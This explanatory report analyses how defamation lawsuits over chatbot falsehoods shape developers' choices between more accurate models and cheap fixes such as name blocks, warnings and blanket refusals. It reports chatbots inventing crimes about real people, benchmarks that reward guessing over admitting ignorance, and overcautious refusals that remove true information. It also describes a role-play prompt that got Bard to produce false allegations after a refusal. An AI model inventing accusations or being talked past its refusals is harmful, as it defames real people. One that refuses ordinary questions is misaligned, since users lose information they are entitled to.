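# Do Lawsuits over AI Falsehoods Produce Honest Models, or Refusals and Patches?

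## How AI systems come to defame people, and what a developer can do about it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one short piece at a time, which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions. ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, runs on such a model, as do the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Both products have made false and damaging statements about real people. *AI hallucinations* (2025), published by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, describes what happened when a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of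 his children.

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. People defamed by chatbots have begun to sue, which gives developers a reason to change their systems. A developer could build a model that answers accurately more often and indicates when it lacks the information to answer. It could also block the chatbot from discussing certain people, or people in general, which costs far less and removes the defamatory statement just as well.

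### Why a model invents facts about people

A company can correct a wrong birthday in its customer database by editing a row, but a language model has no such row to edit. Binns and Edwards (2024) explain in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that this makes correction hard because a developer can't test every prompt, whereas a database owner can try every query and see which ones return a person's data. A prompt can be any text, a small change of wording can alter the answer, and the model picks each next word partly at random.

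Prediction also produces details that no source contains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The training text contains many sentences that give someone's date of birth, so a date is likely to come next, but no pattern in the text favors one date over another. A model that has fitted its data well therefore spreads its probability across the whole calendar. It picks a day at random, states it as confidently as it would Einstein's birthday, and is wrong 364 times in 365.

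Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about facts that follow no pattern. Suppose the training text holds N examples of such facts, and let sr be the share of those examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the text. After the first stage of training, before the developer teaches the model to answer questions, its error rate is, with probability of at least 99%, no lower than

sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

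Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms total about 0.02. If 20% of the birthdays occur only once, a model with δ near zero will give false answers at least 18% of the time. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the share of things a sample has missed from the share it contains exactly once. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

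Despite the theorem, a finished product need not invent facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer more often, but they say it hasn't because tests reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance.

Training data contains little about most people. A private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never. By contrast, *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three models in its test recalled public figures' gender and age more than 97% of the time. In *ADAM*, Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) generated multiple-choice questions from a database of about four million people and ranked the people by views of their Wikipedia pages. On simple recall, one leading model answered 73.2% of questions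 correctly for the least-viewed group and 89.5% for the most-viewed, while a weaker model answered 19.0% and 45.7% correctly. Everyone in that database has a Wikipedia page, so an ordinary private person would rank below even the least-viewed group.

A subject's fame affects the kind of errors a model makes as well as the number. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, by how well known their subjects were. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of the answers were falsehoods with no connection to anything the model had learned about the subject. That share fell to 34% for the most-viewed subjects, while falsehoods built on real associations rose from 1% to 14%. ChatGPT's error about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, looks like a falsehood built on a real association. According to Binns and Edwards, ChatGPT named him as a guilty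 party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower.

A model's statements about famous subjects are not always more likely to be true than its statements about obscure ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the known facts about popular subjects and 34% of those about obscure ones, but 62% of its statements about popular subjects were true, compared with 69% for obscure subjects. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, so the pattern depends on the model.

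Models can confuse people who share a name even when they are given good sources. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and gave models Wikipedia passages from which to write a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth date with an American football figure's death date. Some Wikipedia page supported every fact in the paragraph, so a standard accuracy score rated it at 100%. A stricter score, which requires all the facts to fit one person, was 8% to 16% lower for the models that mixed people up. ChatGPT did better than the open models. All of these models are now old, but the error still occurs. According to a Globe and Mail report in the AI Incident Database, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in 2025 after Google's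 summary combined his biography with that of another man with the same last name and described MacIsaac as a sex offender.

### What a claimant must show

American courts commonly use the four-part definition of defamation in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law. As quoted in a Rhode Island decision on Justia, it requires the claimant to prove that the publisher made a false and defamatory statement about them, communicated it to a third party without legal privilege, was at fault, and caused harm, though the law presumes harm for some kinds of statement. The Digital Media Law Project's legal guide describes a defamatory statement as one that exposes a person to hatred, ridicule or contempt, lowers them in their peers' esteem, or injures them in their trade. To prove fault, a private person must show at least negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable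 care, while a public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Each element is hard to apply to a chatbot. A newspaper prints one article for thousands of readers, while a chatbot may produce a sentence once, for one user, and never repeat it. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), an American law firm's summary of the early cases, notes that it is unsettled whether the publisher of such a sentence is the company, the user who typed the question, or nobody. Fault is even harder to establish, because no employee wrote or read the words. Holmen would probably have failed to prove communication, since he was the only known reader of the false story. In his complaint, quoted in Fortune (2025), he feared harm if the outputs "were reproduced or somehow leaked in his community".

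German law starts from the general right of personality, which courts derive from the constitution's protection of dignity and free development. A claimant can seek a court order to stop an infringement without proving carelessness, but damages require that proof. Binns and Edwards cite a 2013 Federal Court of Justice case in which a company objected that Google's search suggestions falsely linked it with Scientology. Because the infringement lies in what the words do to the person, a German court has less need to find an author with a state of mind.

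Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever processes personal data to keep it accurate, and it gives people rights to have errors corrected or erased, even errors that don't harm their reputation, such as a wrong birthday. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) announced a complaint about such a birthday error on behalf of a public figure whom Fortune (2024) identified as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The same error would not support a claim under American defamation law, because a false birthday exposes nobody to contempt.

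Experts disagree about whether the duty applies to the model itself. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model holds no personal data because it stores only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. Binns and Edwards reply that encryption also makes a name unreadable, yet the encrypted name is still personal data for anyone who has the key. A developer would have to clean its training data if the commissioner is right, and might have to change the model if Binns and Edwards are right.

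### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Nora Velling is a hypothetical dentist in a small town. Nobody has ever sued her, but a dentist of the same name in another state once lost a malpractice case. A prospective patient asks a chatbot whether anyone has sued Dr Velling.

Suppose the model absorbed the other woman's case under the shared name and answers that a patient won damages from her. The answer is false, so it counts against the model's accuracy, and it defames her. It is still honest in the sense that it matches what the model internally represents as true. Now suppose instead that the model has no information about her and answers flatly that nobody has ever sued her. That answer happens to be correct and does her no harm, but it is dishonest, because honesty also requires a model to admit what it does not know. The honest reply would have been "I have no information about her."

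Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so an answer about one dentist isn't enough to judge it. If a calibrated model answers the same question about a thousand dentists, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be true. A model can be calibrated without being informative. If one dentist in ten ever faces a lawsuit, a model that gave every dentist a 90% chance of never having faced one would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the patient no information specific to Dr Velling.

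Real systems don't always have these properties together either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* concludes that a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and only weakly whether the thing is true. A method that reads those signals could catch the bluff about Dr Velling, but would probably miss the error of attributing her namesake's lawsuit to her. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions about obscure subjects that two small models had answered wrongly with near-certainty. In more than a third of them, the start of the right answer was not among the model's hundred most likely candidates. In those cases the model was not hiding the right answer, and an honest response could only have admitted not knowing it.

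General honesty is the wider aim: the same candour about the next dentist, and about chemistry or tax law, where no claimant is waiting.

### What a developer can do

Suppose the false answer appears and Dr Velling's lawyer writes to the developer. Such a complaint, which lawyers call notice, identifies a specific false statement and may give the developer a legal duty to act. The table lists the possible responses. The costs and speeds are rough estimates based on how each technique works, not figures from any developer's accounts.

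| Response | Rough cost | Speed | Changes the model itself? | True information it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training (more and cleaner data, corrected facts) | High | Months | Yes | Little by intention, though removing or editing facts can damage unrelated knowledge |
| Retrieval of sources before answering | Moderate, and recurs with every question | Weeks to build, then quick | No | Little, if the search finds the right person |
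| Abstention when confidence is low | Moderate to high | Weeks to months | Usually | Correct answers that the model held with low confidence |
| Refusal of a class of questions, such as lawsuits against individuals | Low | Days | Only if the developer trains it in | Every true answer in the class |
| Uniform hedge | Almost nothing | Hours | No | None, but the reader cannot tell sound answers from doubtful ones |
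| Name block | Almost nothing per name | Hours | No | Everything about the person, and about every namesake |
| Output filter | Low to moderate | Days to weeks | No | True statements that resemble the forbidden ones |
| Withdrawal of the product | The product's whole income | Immediate | No | Everything the product offered |

Better training can help the most people, but its effect on any one complaint is the least certain. A developer can retrain without the offending documents, or use "unlearning", which tries to remove their influence without retraining from scratch. Binns and Edwards cite experiments in which unlearning the first 0.8 million documents badly damaged a model's general ability, and continuing to 3.3 million did little further damage. They infer that hundreds of thousands of requests would significantly degrade a model. For scale, they note that Google handled about three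 million requests to remove search results in five years. Researchers can also find a single association inside a model and overwrite it, at some risk to its performance elsewhere. Although this changes the model itself, it is still a narrow fix, meaning a change aimed only at the statement, person or topic complained of. It would correct what the model says about Dr Velling, but the model would be just as likely to invent a lawsuit involving another dentist.

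Retrieval works well when a good source exists. In tests by Cekinmez and colleagues, models that received records from the database scored between 86.5% and about 98% on recall questions about the least-viewed people. The questions came from the same database, however, so the records contained the answers. Holmen's case is better evidence of how retrieval works in practice. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began searching the web for people, although the false association may remain in the model. But a search for Dr Velling might find only her namesake's court case.

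The cheap measures are already in use. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives users a blanket warning that they "should not rely on the factual accuracy of output from our models". On the birthday complaint, noyb says OpenAI claimed that it could not correct the date, and that it could block data on prompts such as the complainant's name only by blocking all information about him. Handling such complaints one by one also costs more than the software. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks applicants for links to the chats, reasons and proof of identity, and adds that the company cannot independently investigate disputed facts.

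Developers rarely withdraw a model, but Stanford University took down Alpaca in 2023, partly because it hallucinated. Italy's privacy regulator forced a short interruption of ChatGPT the same year.

Blocking Dr Velling's name and training the model to admit when it doesn't know something would look much the same to Dr Velling, since either would stop the false claim about a lawsuit. But the two fixes differ greatly in cost to the developer, and they have different effects on patients who ask about other dentists. The training would give those patients more honest answers, while the name block would leave the model making things up as before. This report asks which fix legal pressure leads developers to choose.

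## What a penalty for false statements does to the choice between answering and staying silent

Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best if it always guesses. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that guessing scores best whatever probabilities a model assigns, since some answer always has a chance of being right.

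In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, though possibly less than for a passable answer that contains falsehoods. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an admission of ignorance whenever the search finds nothing.

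A less honest model can score higher on accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions and got more than three-quarters of those answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

### How a penalty sets a confidence threshold

Suppose that a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering when

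p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t

The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model must be for answering to have a better expected score than staying silent. If a correct answer earns 1 point and silence earns 0, a penalty of 1 point sets that threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Some school exams have long scored answers this way and told candidates the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by stating the scoring rule in each question.

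They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple check, in which it answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%, although its wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, from about 28% of questions to about 9%, as worked out from the published scores. A developer that cared only about accuracy would therefore have rejected the check. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

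With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The experiment used default settings and was not a controlled comparison between models, and newer models may do better. Even so, it shows that telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't ensure that it declines to answer when it should.

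Whether a penalty could eliminate false statements depends on whether silence counts as an error. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable. For any list of models, their proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. A model that declined that question would also be marked wrong, so the proof doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods. A high enough penalty can always stop the false statements, but it stops some true ones too.

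### Legal costs as a penalty

Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty might reflect the real-world harm of an error, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Courts do try to put a monetary value on that harm, case by case, after it has happened. The following extension to liability is an illustration that does not come from Kalai and colleagues, and all its figures are invented.

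Let v be what a true answer is worth to the developer, and h the trust it loses when users notice an error. Let q be the chance that a false answer leads to a legal claim, and L the cost of that claim, so that qL is the expected legal cost of a false answer. If silence costs nothing, answering pays when

pv − (1 − p)(h + qL) > 0, or p > (h + qL)/(v + h + qL)

With v = 1, h = 0.5 and no legal cost, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Adding an expected legal cost of 8.5 raises it to 9/10, or 90%. A benchmark penalty of 9 gives the same threshold, and at that penalty staying silent scored higher than all four models.

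The legal cost depends on who the answer is about. Suppose a true answer earns the developer one cent and a legal claim costs $50,000 including lawyers. The expected legal cost of a false answer is then 8.5 cents if 17 in every ten million lead to a claim. That rate might fit a businessman who has sued newspapers before and has staff who look up his name. Dr Velling may never see what the chatbot tells her patients, and may not be able to afford a lawyer if she does. If one in a hundred million false answers about her leads to a claim, the expected legal cost is a twentieth of a cent and the threshold for answering is 35%. A developer that followed these incentives exactly would let the chatbot repeat a statement about Dr Velling that was 50% likely to be true, but withhold an equally doubtful one about the businessman. Models invent more about obscure people, so the threshold would stay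 low for the people they invent most about.

Refusing to answer can hurt the developer, since users may leave a chatbot that keeps declining. If each refusal loses the developer 0.5, that amount is subtracted from the numerator of the fraction. The threshold with legal costs falls from 90% to 85%. The threshold without them falls from 33% to zero, so the developer does best if the chatbot always guesses. Commercial pressure of that size would reward guessing, just as the benchmarks do.

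Putting the same warning under every answer also lowers the threshold if courts give it weight, even though it makes no answer more accurate. If the warning halves the chance of a successful claim, the expected legal cost of a false answer drops to 4.25 and the threshold to 83%, so the developer gains by giving answers that it would have withheld before.

### Which fix costs least

The threshold applies to one answer at a time, but a developer chooses a policy for all of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot makes 10 million false statements about people in a year and 200 of those people complain. Blocking a name costs $5,000, mostly in staff time, so blocking all 200 costs $1 million and stops too few false statements to affect the total. A better model costs $20 million a year and makes 80% fewer false statements. It would leave 40 complaints, which the developer could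 settle by blocking those names for another $0.2 million. Refusing every question about people would stop all the false statements but lose $40 million in income.

If complaints are the only legal cost, name blocks cost $1 million and the better model costs $20.2 million. If there is also a $3 charge on every false statement, whether or not anyone complains about it, the 10 million false statements cost $30 million and the better model becomes the cheapest choice.

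| Charge per false statement | Name blocks | Better model | Refusing all questions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $20.2 million | $40 million |
| $3 | $31 million | $26.2 million | $40 million |
| $12 | $121 million | $44.2 million | $40 million |

Name blocks are the cheapest choice for the developer up to a charge of $2.40, the better model is cheapest from there to $9.90, and refusing to discuss people at all is cheapest above that. If answers about people earned less than $25 million a year, the better model would never be cheapest, and the developer would go straight from name blocks to refusal as the charge rose. If they earned less than $1 million, refusal would be cheapest even with no charge.

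Even without a charge, the better model would be cheaper if more than 5,000 people complained a year, or one for every 2,000 false statements. At exactly 5,000 complaints, name blocks alone would cost $25 million, the same as the better model plus the blocks it still needed. Name blocks are cheaper in this example because only one false statement in 50,000 produces a complaint. A charge on every false statement would not depend on complaints, but someone would have to count the statements, and usually only the user sees them.

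### Why true answers earn the developer too little

*Optimal Liability for Libel* (Bar-Gill and Hamdani, 2002) describes the same sequence for a hypothetical newspaper with a tip that a politician is having an affair. The tip is 70% likely to be true, and printing the story earns $50,000 whether or not it is true. The newspaper can pay an investigator $10,000 for a 60% chance of finding out whether the tip is true, or $20,000 for an 80% chance. If the investigation is inconclusive, the story is still 70% likely to be true. The newspaper pays damages only if it prints a false story, and its best choice changes as the damages rise.

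| Damages for a false story | What the newspaper does | Chance that it prints a falsehood | Chance that it prints the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $115,741 | Prints without checking | 30% | 70% |
| $115,741 to $238,095 | Pays for the $10,000 check | 8.4% | 61.6% |
| $238,095 to $357,143 | Pays for the $20,000 check | 4.2% | 65.8% |
| Above $357,143 | Prints nothing | 0% | 0% |

Checking leads the newspaper to drop some true stories, because an inconclusive investigation sometimes wrongly suggests that a story is false, but it drops fewer with the better check. Higher damages improve the newspaper's reporting up to $357,143, and above that amount it stops reporting.

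The newspaper stays silent too often because it doesn't receive the full value of a true story. Rival papers can repeat the news, readers can pass it on for free, and people who never bought the paper gain if the story discourages corruption. Bar-Gill and Hamdani conclude that publishers who must pay for the full harm of their falsehoods will publish too little. They say publishers will also check too little, since part of the benefit of getting a story right goes to other people. Hollander concludes in *The Economics of Libel Litigation* that liability rules should therefore encourage the media to produce more information.

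The argument carries over to chatbots, although fewer outsiders benefit from an answer that only one user reads. The developer typically charges a flat subscription or nothing, so a patient who learns that a court found her dentist negligent, and who may avoid a serious injury as a result, pays the same as someone who asked for a pancake recipe.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a true answer is worth 4 in total, of which the developer receives 1, and that a false answer does harm of 9, all of which the developer must pay. The developer then gains from answering only when confidence is above 90%. Counting everyone's gains and losses, an answer is worth giving when confidence is above 9/13, or about 69%. Answers with confidence between 69% and 90% are therefore withheld, though people would on average be better off hearing them.

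A court could correct this by cutting the penalty to 2.25, which lowers the developer's threshold for answering to 69%, but the cut also weakens the incentive to build a more accurate model. Turning a false answer into a true one would be worth 13 to everyone combined but only 3.25 to the developer. Raising the penalty to 12 would increase the developer's gain to 13, but it would also raise the threshold to 92%, so the developer would withhold even more true answers. No single penalty sets both the threshold and the incentive for accuracy correctly, so in this example the developer would need to pay 9 for each false answer and also receive an extra 3 for each true one.

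Bar-Gill and Hamdani prove a version of this for libel, in a model where even a true story harms the politician it covers. In their solution, when checking is worth the cost, damages for a false story should equal the public benefit of a true one, because penalizing a false story encourages checking as strongly as rewarding a true one would. When checking isn't worth the cost, damages should be zero if the expected benefit of publishing exceeds the harm, and high enough to prevent publication if it doesn't.

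The first rule can still silence a publisher. If a true story about the politician were worth $400,000 to the public and publication harmed him by $150,000, spending $20,000 to check the story would leave society $138,200 better off on average. But with damages of $400,000, the newspaper would expect to lose $1,800 by checking and printing, so it would print nothing. The rule also requires courts to estimate the public value of a true statement, which is harder to measure than a claimant's loss.

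### Assumptions that change the result

The threshold formula assumes that only false answers cost the developer money, but courts make mistakes, and people may complain about true answers that embarrass them. If each true answer carried an expected legal cost of 0.5, half its value to the developer, the 90% threshold would rise to 95%. If that cost reached 1, no level of confidence would make answering worthwhile. Bar-Gill and Hamdani examine the extreme case, in which the publisher pays the same damages for true and false stories. The publisher then gains nothing by checking a story and decides only whether to publish it.

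Studies of defamation law that take account of the audience reach a similar conclusion. Arbel and Mungan (2023), in *Defamation with Bayesian Audiences*, find that when courts make errors, moderate law often does better than very strict or very lax law. *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* explains that strict law deters truthful negative remarks and lax law fails to deter frivolous ones, so speech becomes unreliable either way. If a chatbot never reported true malpractice verdicts, patients could not tell from its answers which dentists had clean records.

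Liability can also make true answers more valuable. Hemel and Porat (2019) call this a "warming effect" in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*. They argue that readers find a statement more credible when the speaker would have to pay for a falsehood, which can raise both the quality and the quantity of speech. If users trusted a chatbot more because its developer faced liability, and this made a true answer worth 2 to the developer instead of 1, the 90% threshold would fall to 82%. The effect depends on users knowing that the developer is liable, and an answer about an obscure dentist would gain little credibility if she is unlikely to sue.

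The formula also assumes that the developer knows how likely each answer is to be true, but all four models in the SimpleQA test were badly overconfident. A developer that can't trust its model's confidence can't apply a 90% threshold, and may do better to refuse the whole subject. If it improves the model's calibration, it can keep the answers that meet the threshold. Better calibration is therefore worth more to a developer when legal costs are high, provided that answers about people earn enough to be worth keeping.

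The $20 million for a general fix is the figure in the cost comparison most open to challenge. The consistency check that cut Gemini's errors by two-thirds needs two extra runs of the model for each question. At half a cent a run, a developer answering 100 million questions about people a year would pay $1 million, the same as for the 200 name blocks. The check would protect everyone the chatbot discusses, including people who never complain, but it would also withhold some correct answers. A developer that counted only complaints would still have little reason to prefer it, since the name blocks settle all 200 complaints at the same cost without withholding those answers.

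## What legal scholars predict, and why avoiding lawsuits is an imperfect measure of truthfulness

A developer that responds only to complaints can handle them one name at a time. A court can also consider whether the developer designed its product carefully, and people who expect liability to improve AI systems put most of their hope in courts doing this.

### The hopeful case

Dr Velling can't test the chatbot, and her patients can't see how it works. Only the developer can make its false answers rarer, so supporters of liability want the developer to pay for the harm those answers cause. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for risks and build protections before release. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that American courts should hold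 developers responsible because chatbots increasingly cause real harm.

Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a related standard for AI systems themselves in *Truthful AI* (2021). Under this standard, systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. The standard requires no proof that a system intended to deceive, and it covers both false accusations and errors that a defamation court would never consider, such as a wrong chemical formula.

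In *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2023) compares chatbots with products that injure people through bad design. A driver whose car catches fire in a minor crash can argue that a careful manufacturer would have put the fuel tank elsewhere, without showing that anyone at the company knew about that crash. Similarly, a private person harmed by a chatbot's false statement could argue that the developer left out a reasonable precaution, even if no employee ever saw the statement.

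*More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, one of the blog posts, suggests what those precautions might be. In many of Volokh's 2023 tests, most of the quotations that chatbots attributed to real people or publications were wrong. A developer could check that each quotation exists in the training data or, if that proved infeasible, stop the chatbot from using quotation marks outside fiction. Volokh also asked ChatGPT for ten law professors with criminal convictions, and it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. When he asked for details, it replied that there were no such allegations. Many users would stop at the first answer, so Volokh suggests that the software could automatically recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

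These precautions would improve truthfulness by different amounts. A quotation check would catch inventions about anyone, whether flattering or damaging. A recheck that runs only on accusations would miss invented praise. Removing the quotation marks would make a false statement look less authoritative, which helps the person it damages, but the statement would still be false.

Negligence claims also give developers a reason to look for errors. Volokh notes that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and other dangers but never mentioned defamation or reputation. He cites a 2007 California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury was evidence that its product was defectively designed. A developer that never tested for false accusations could face the same argument.

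In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh predicts that companies facing unpredictable juries and large legal bills will limit what their systems say about real people, including accurate information. A chatbot probably can't tell reliably whether someone is a public official or a private citizen, so precautions meant for private people may also soften its answers about officials. Rich companies can pay for lawyers and insurance, but new rivals may stay out of the market. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) is more confident that ordinary tort law can handle AI, and warns that statutes written for a new technology can lock in early designs and protect established companies.

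Volokh's remedy for someone who has already complained is much narrower. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he argues that a developer acts with actual malice if it learns that a statement is false and lets the chatbot keep repeating it. The developer could avoid this without adjusting the model by checking every finished answer against a table of known falsehoods. Volokh accepts that this filter would block some harmless sentences and miss some reworded falsehoods, but he thinks such reasonable steps should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. If Dr Velling's lawyer wrote to the developer, a fix of this kind would satisfy the rule.

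Only the negligence claim concerns how the model was designed, and public figures can't win by proving negligence alone. The hopeful prediction therefore depends heavily on lawsuits by private people like Dr Velling, who rarely reach court.

### Cheaper ways to avoid a claim

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, expect liability to reward some bad designs as well as good ones. They argue that if a developer can't predict what its model will say about someone, defamation law may encourage systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing about them. Software can tell praise from criticism much more easily than truth from falsehood. By 2023 several models scored above 97% on a popular test of telling praise from criticism, while automated fact-checking gave inconsistent results. But a chatbot that said only positive things would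 hide the crimes of historical figures from students, and could conceal true information about a sexual predator.

A chatbot that refuses a question can still produce falsehoods when the prompt changes. When the three researchers asked Google's Bard chatbot about accusations against Henderson, it declined to answer. When they began the question with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct, with invented quotations from him.

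Adding a warning is even easier, but Volokh and Henderson's team think a general warning will rarely defeat a defamation claim. In an excerpt from *Large Libel Models* on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh points out that a warning can't work as a contractual waiver, and Dr Velling never agreed to the chatbot's terms anyway. Henderson and colleagues think a warning would matter only if it made the user understand that the answer was untrue. They mention lawyers who submitted cases invented by ChatGPT to a court despite its warnings. In lawsuits that depend on whether someone reasonably relied on an answer, however, a developer could argue that nobody should have trusted a system that came with a warning. The developer might then add more warnings and do less to improve accuracy.

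After users found several names that ChatGPT would not print, the technology news site Techdirt published *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. The article suggests that blocking names may be the least costly way for companies to avoid nuisance legal threats, but calls the practice unsustainable. It argues that liability should fall on a user who publishes a chatbot's claim without checking it, rather than on the developer. That rule would remove the developer's legal reasons both to block names and to make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

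But a false answer can do great harm even if no user repeats it. In his earlier post *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh imagines a doctor, Jane Schmane, whom an AI program falsely describes as guilty of malpractice, using an invented quotation. Patients have plenty of other doctors to choose from, so most won't check the quotation before going elsewhere. Together their decisions could ruin her practice, but under Techdirt's rule she would have nobody to sue because no user has published anything.

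Volokh sees value in treating an AI answer as a first step in research, much as the police treat a tip. But the police investigate tips, and the law can punish people who lie to them. A chatbot's user may do no further research, and anyone accused in its answer has no chance to reply. Volokh also expects users to check less as the answers become more reliable.

### Why a developer might avoid knowing

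Henderson and colleagues warn that where a claimant must prove recklessness or knowledge, a developer may protect itself by not investigating what its model says or why. Courts deciding whether a publisher acted with actual malice have generally required knowledge about the particular claim, so knowing that models sometimes invent things may not be enough. A developer that tested its model on a million names would have a list of falsehoods it knew about, and it could avoid having that list by not testing.

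Avoiding knowledge of a model's errors doesn't always protect its developer. The US Supreme Court has held that purposeful avoidance of the truth can establish actual malice, in a case where nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that supported the claimant's side. In a negligence case, failing to look for a known type of error can itself count against the developer.

Human feedback creates a similar dilemma. Developers can reduce false statements by paying people to write or rate answers and training the model on their work. But suppose a reviewer corrects an answer that attributed the namesake's lawsuit to Dr Velling, and a later version of the chatbot repeats the error. Her lawyer could use the correction as evidence that the company knew the model made this mistake, and that evidence wouldn't exist if nobody had reviewed the answer.

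Human feedback may also weaken a developer's protection under Section 230, an American law that generally shields online services from liability for information provided by others. Henderson and colleagues argue that when a company hires contractors to write training answers, it looks more like the author of what the model says. A system that only quotes other websites is more likely to keep the protection, which gives developers a reason to prefer quotation even when it makes the product worse. But quotation doesn't guarantee truth. Google once answered a search about what to do when someone has a seizure by quoting a list of things not to do. Courts might not protect a quotation that reversed its source's meaning, however.

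The dilemma is weaker in negligence cases, because correcting errors can show that the developer took reasonable care. It would also be weaker if courts accepted general knowledge that models invent things as sufficient, since every developer already has that knowledge. Henderson and colleagues propose dropping the state-of-mind test for AI-generated speech and holding developers liable only if they failed to use standard practices for reducing falsehoods. They also argue that a good-faith effort to remove false speech should not increase a company's liability.

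Human feedback can reduce models' honesty even without legal risk. Henderson and colleagues report that it consistently worsens models' calibration, so training that removes a false accusation could also make the model's stated confidence less reliable.

### Claims paid as a measure of truthfulness

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If a government pays hospitals according to how many patients survive surgery, a hospital can raise its survival rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. The rate then becomes a less reliable measure of how good its surgeons are.

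Suppose a developer judges its chatbot by how much it pays in defamation claims, while the public wants truthful, calibrated answers. A false answer leads to a payment only if it damages a living person or an existing organization, somebody discovers it, and the claimant wins in court or obtains a settlement. The developer can reduce payments by making the chatbot produce fewer false statements, or by ensuring that its false statements fail at least one of these conditions.

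Suppose patients ask about 1,000 dentists, 100 of whom have lost a malpractice case. The table gives invented results for four chatbots.

| Chatbot | True answers | False answers | Dentists falsely accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 960 | 40 | 30 |
| More accurate model | 985 | 15 | 5 |
| Says every dentist has a clean record | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuses every question about dentists | 0 | 0 | 0 |

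The original model wrongly clears ten dentists and falsely accuses 30. The more accurate model also wrongly clears ten but falsely accuses only five, so it is more truthful and would probably draw fewer legal claims. But a developer that cared only about avoiding claims would prefer either of the last two chatbots. The one that says every dentist has a clean record makes two and a half times as many false statements as the original model, and recommends all 100 dentists who lost a case.

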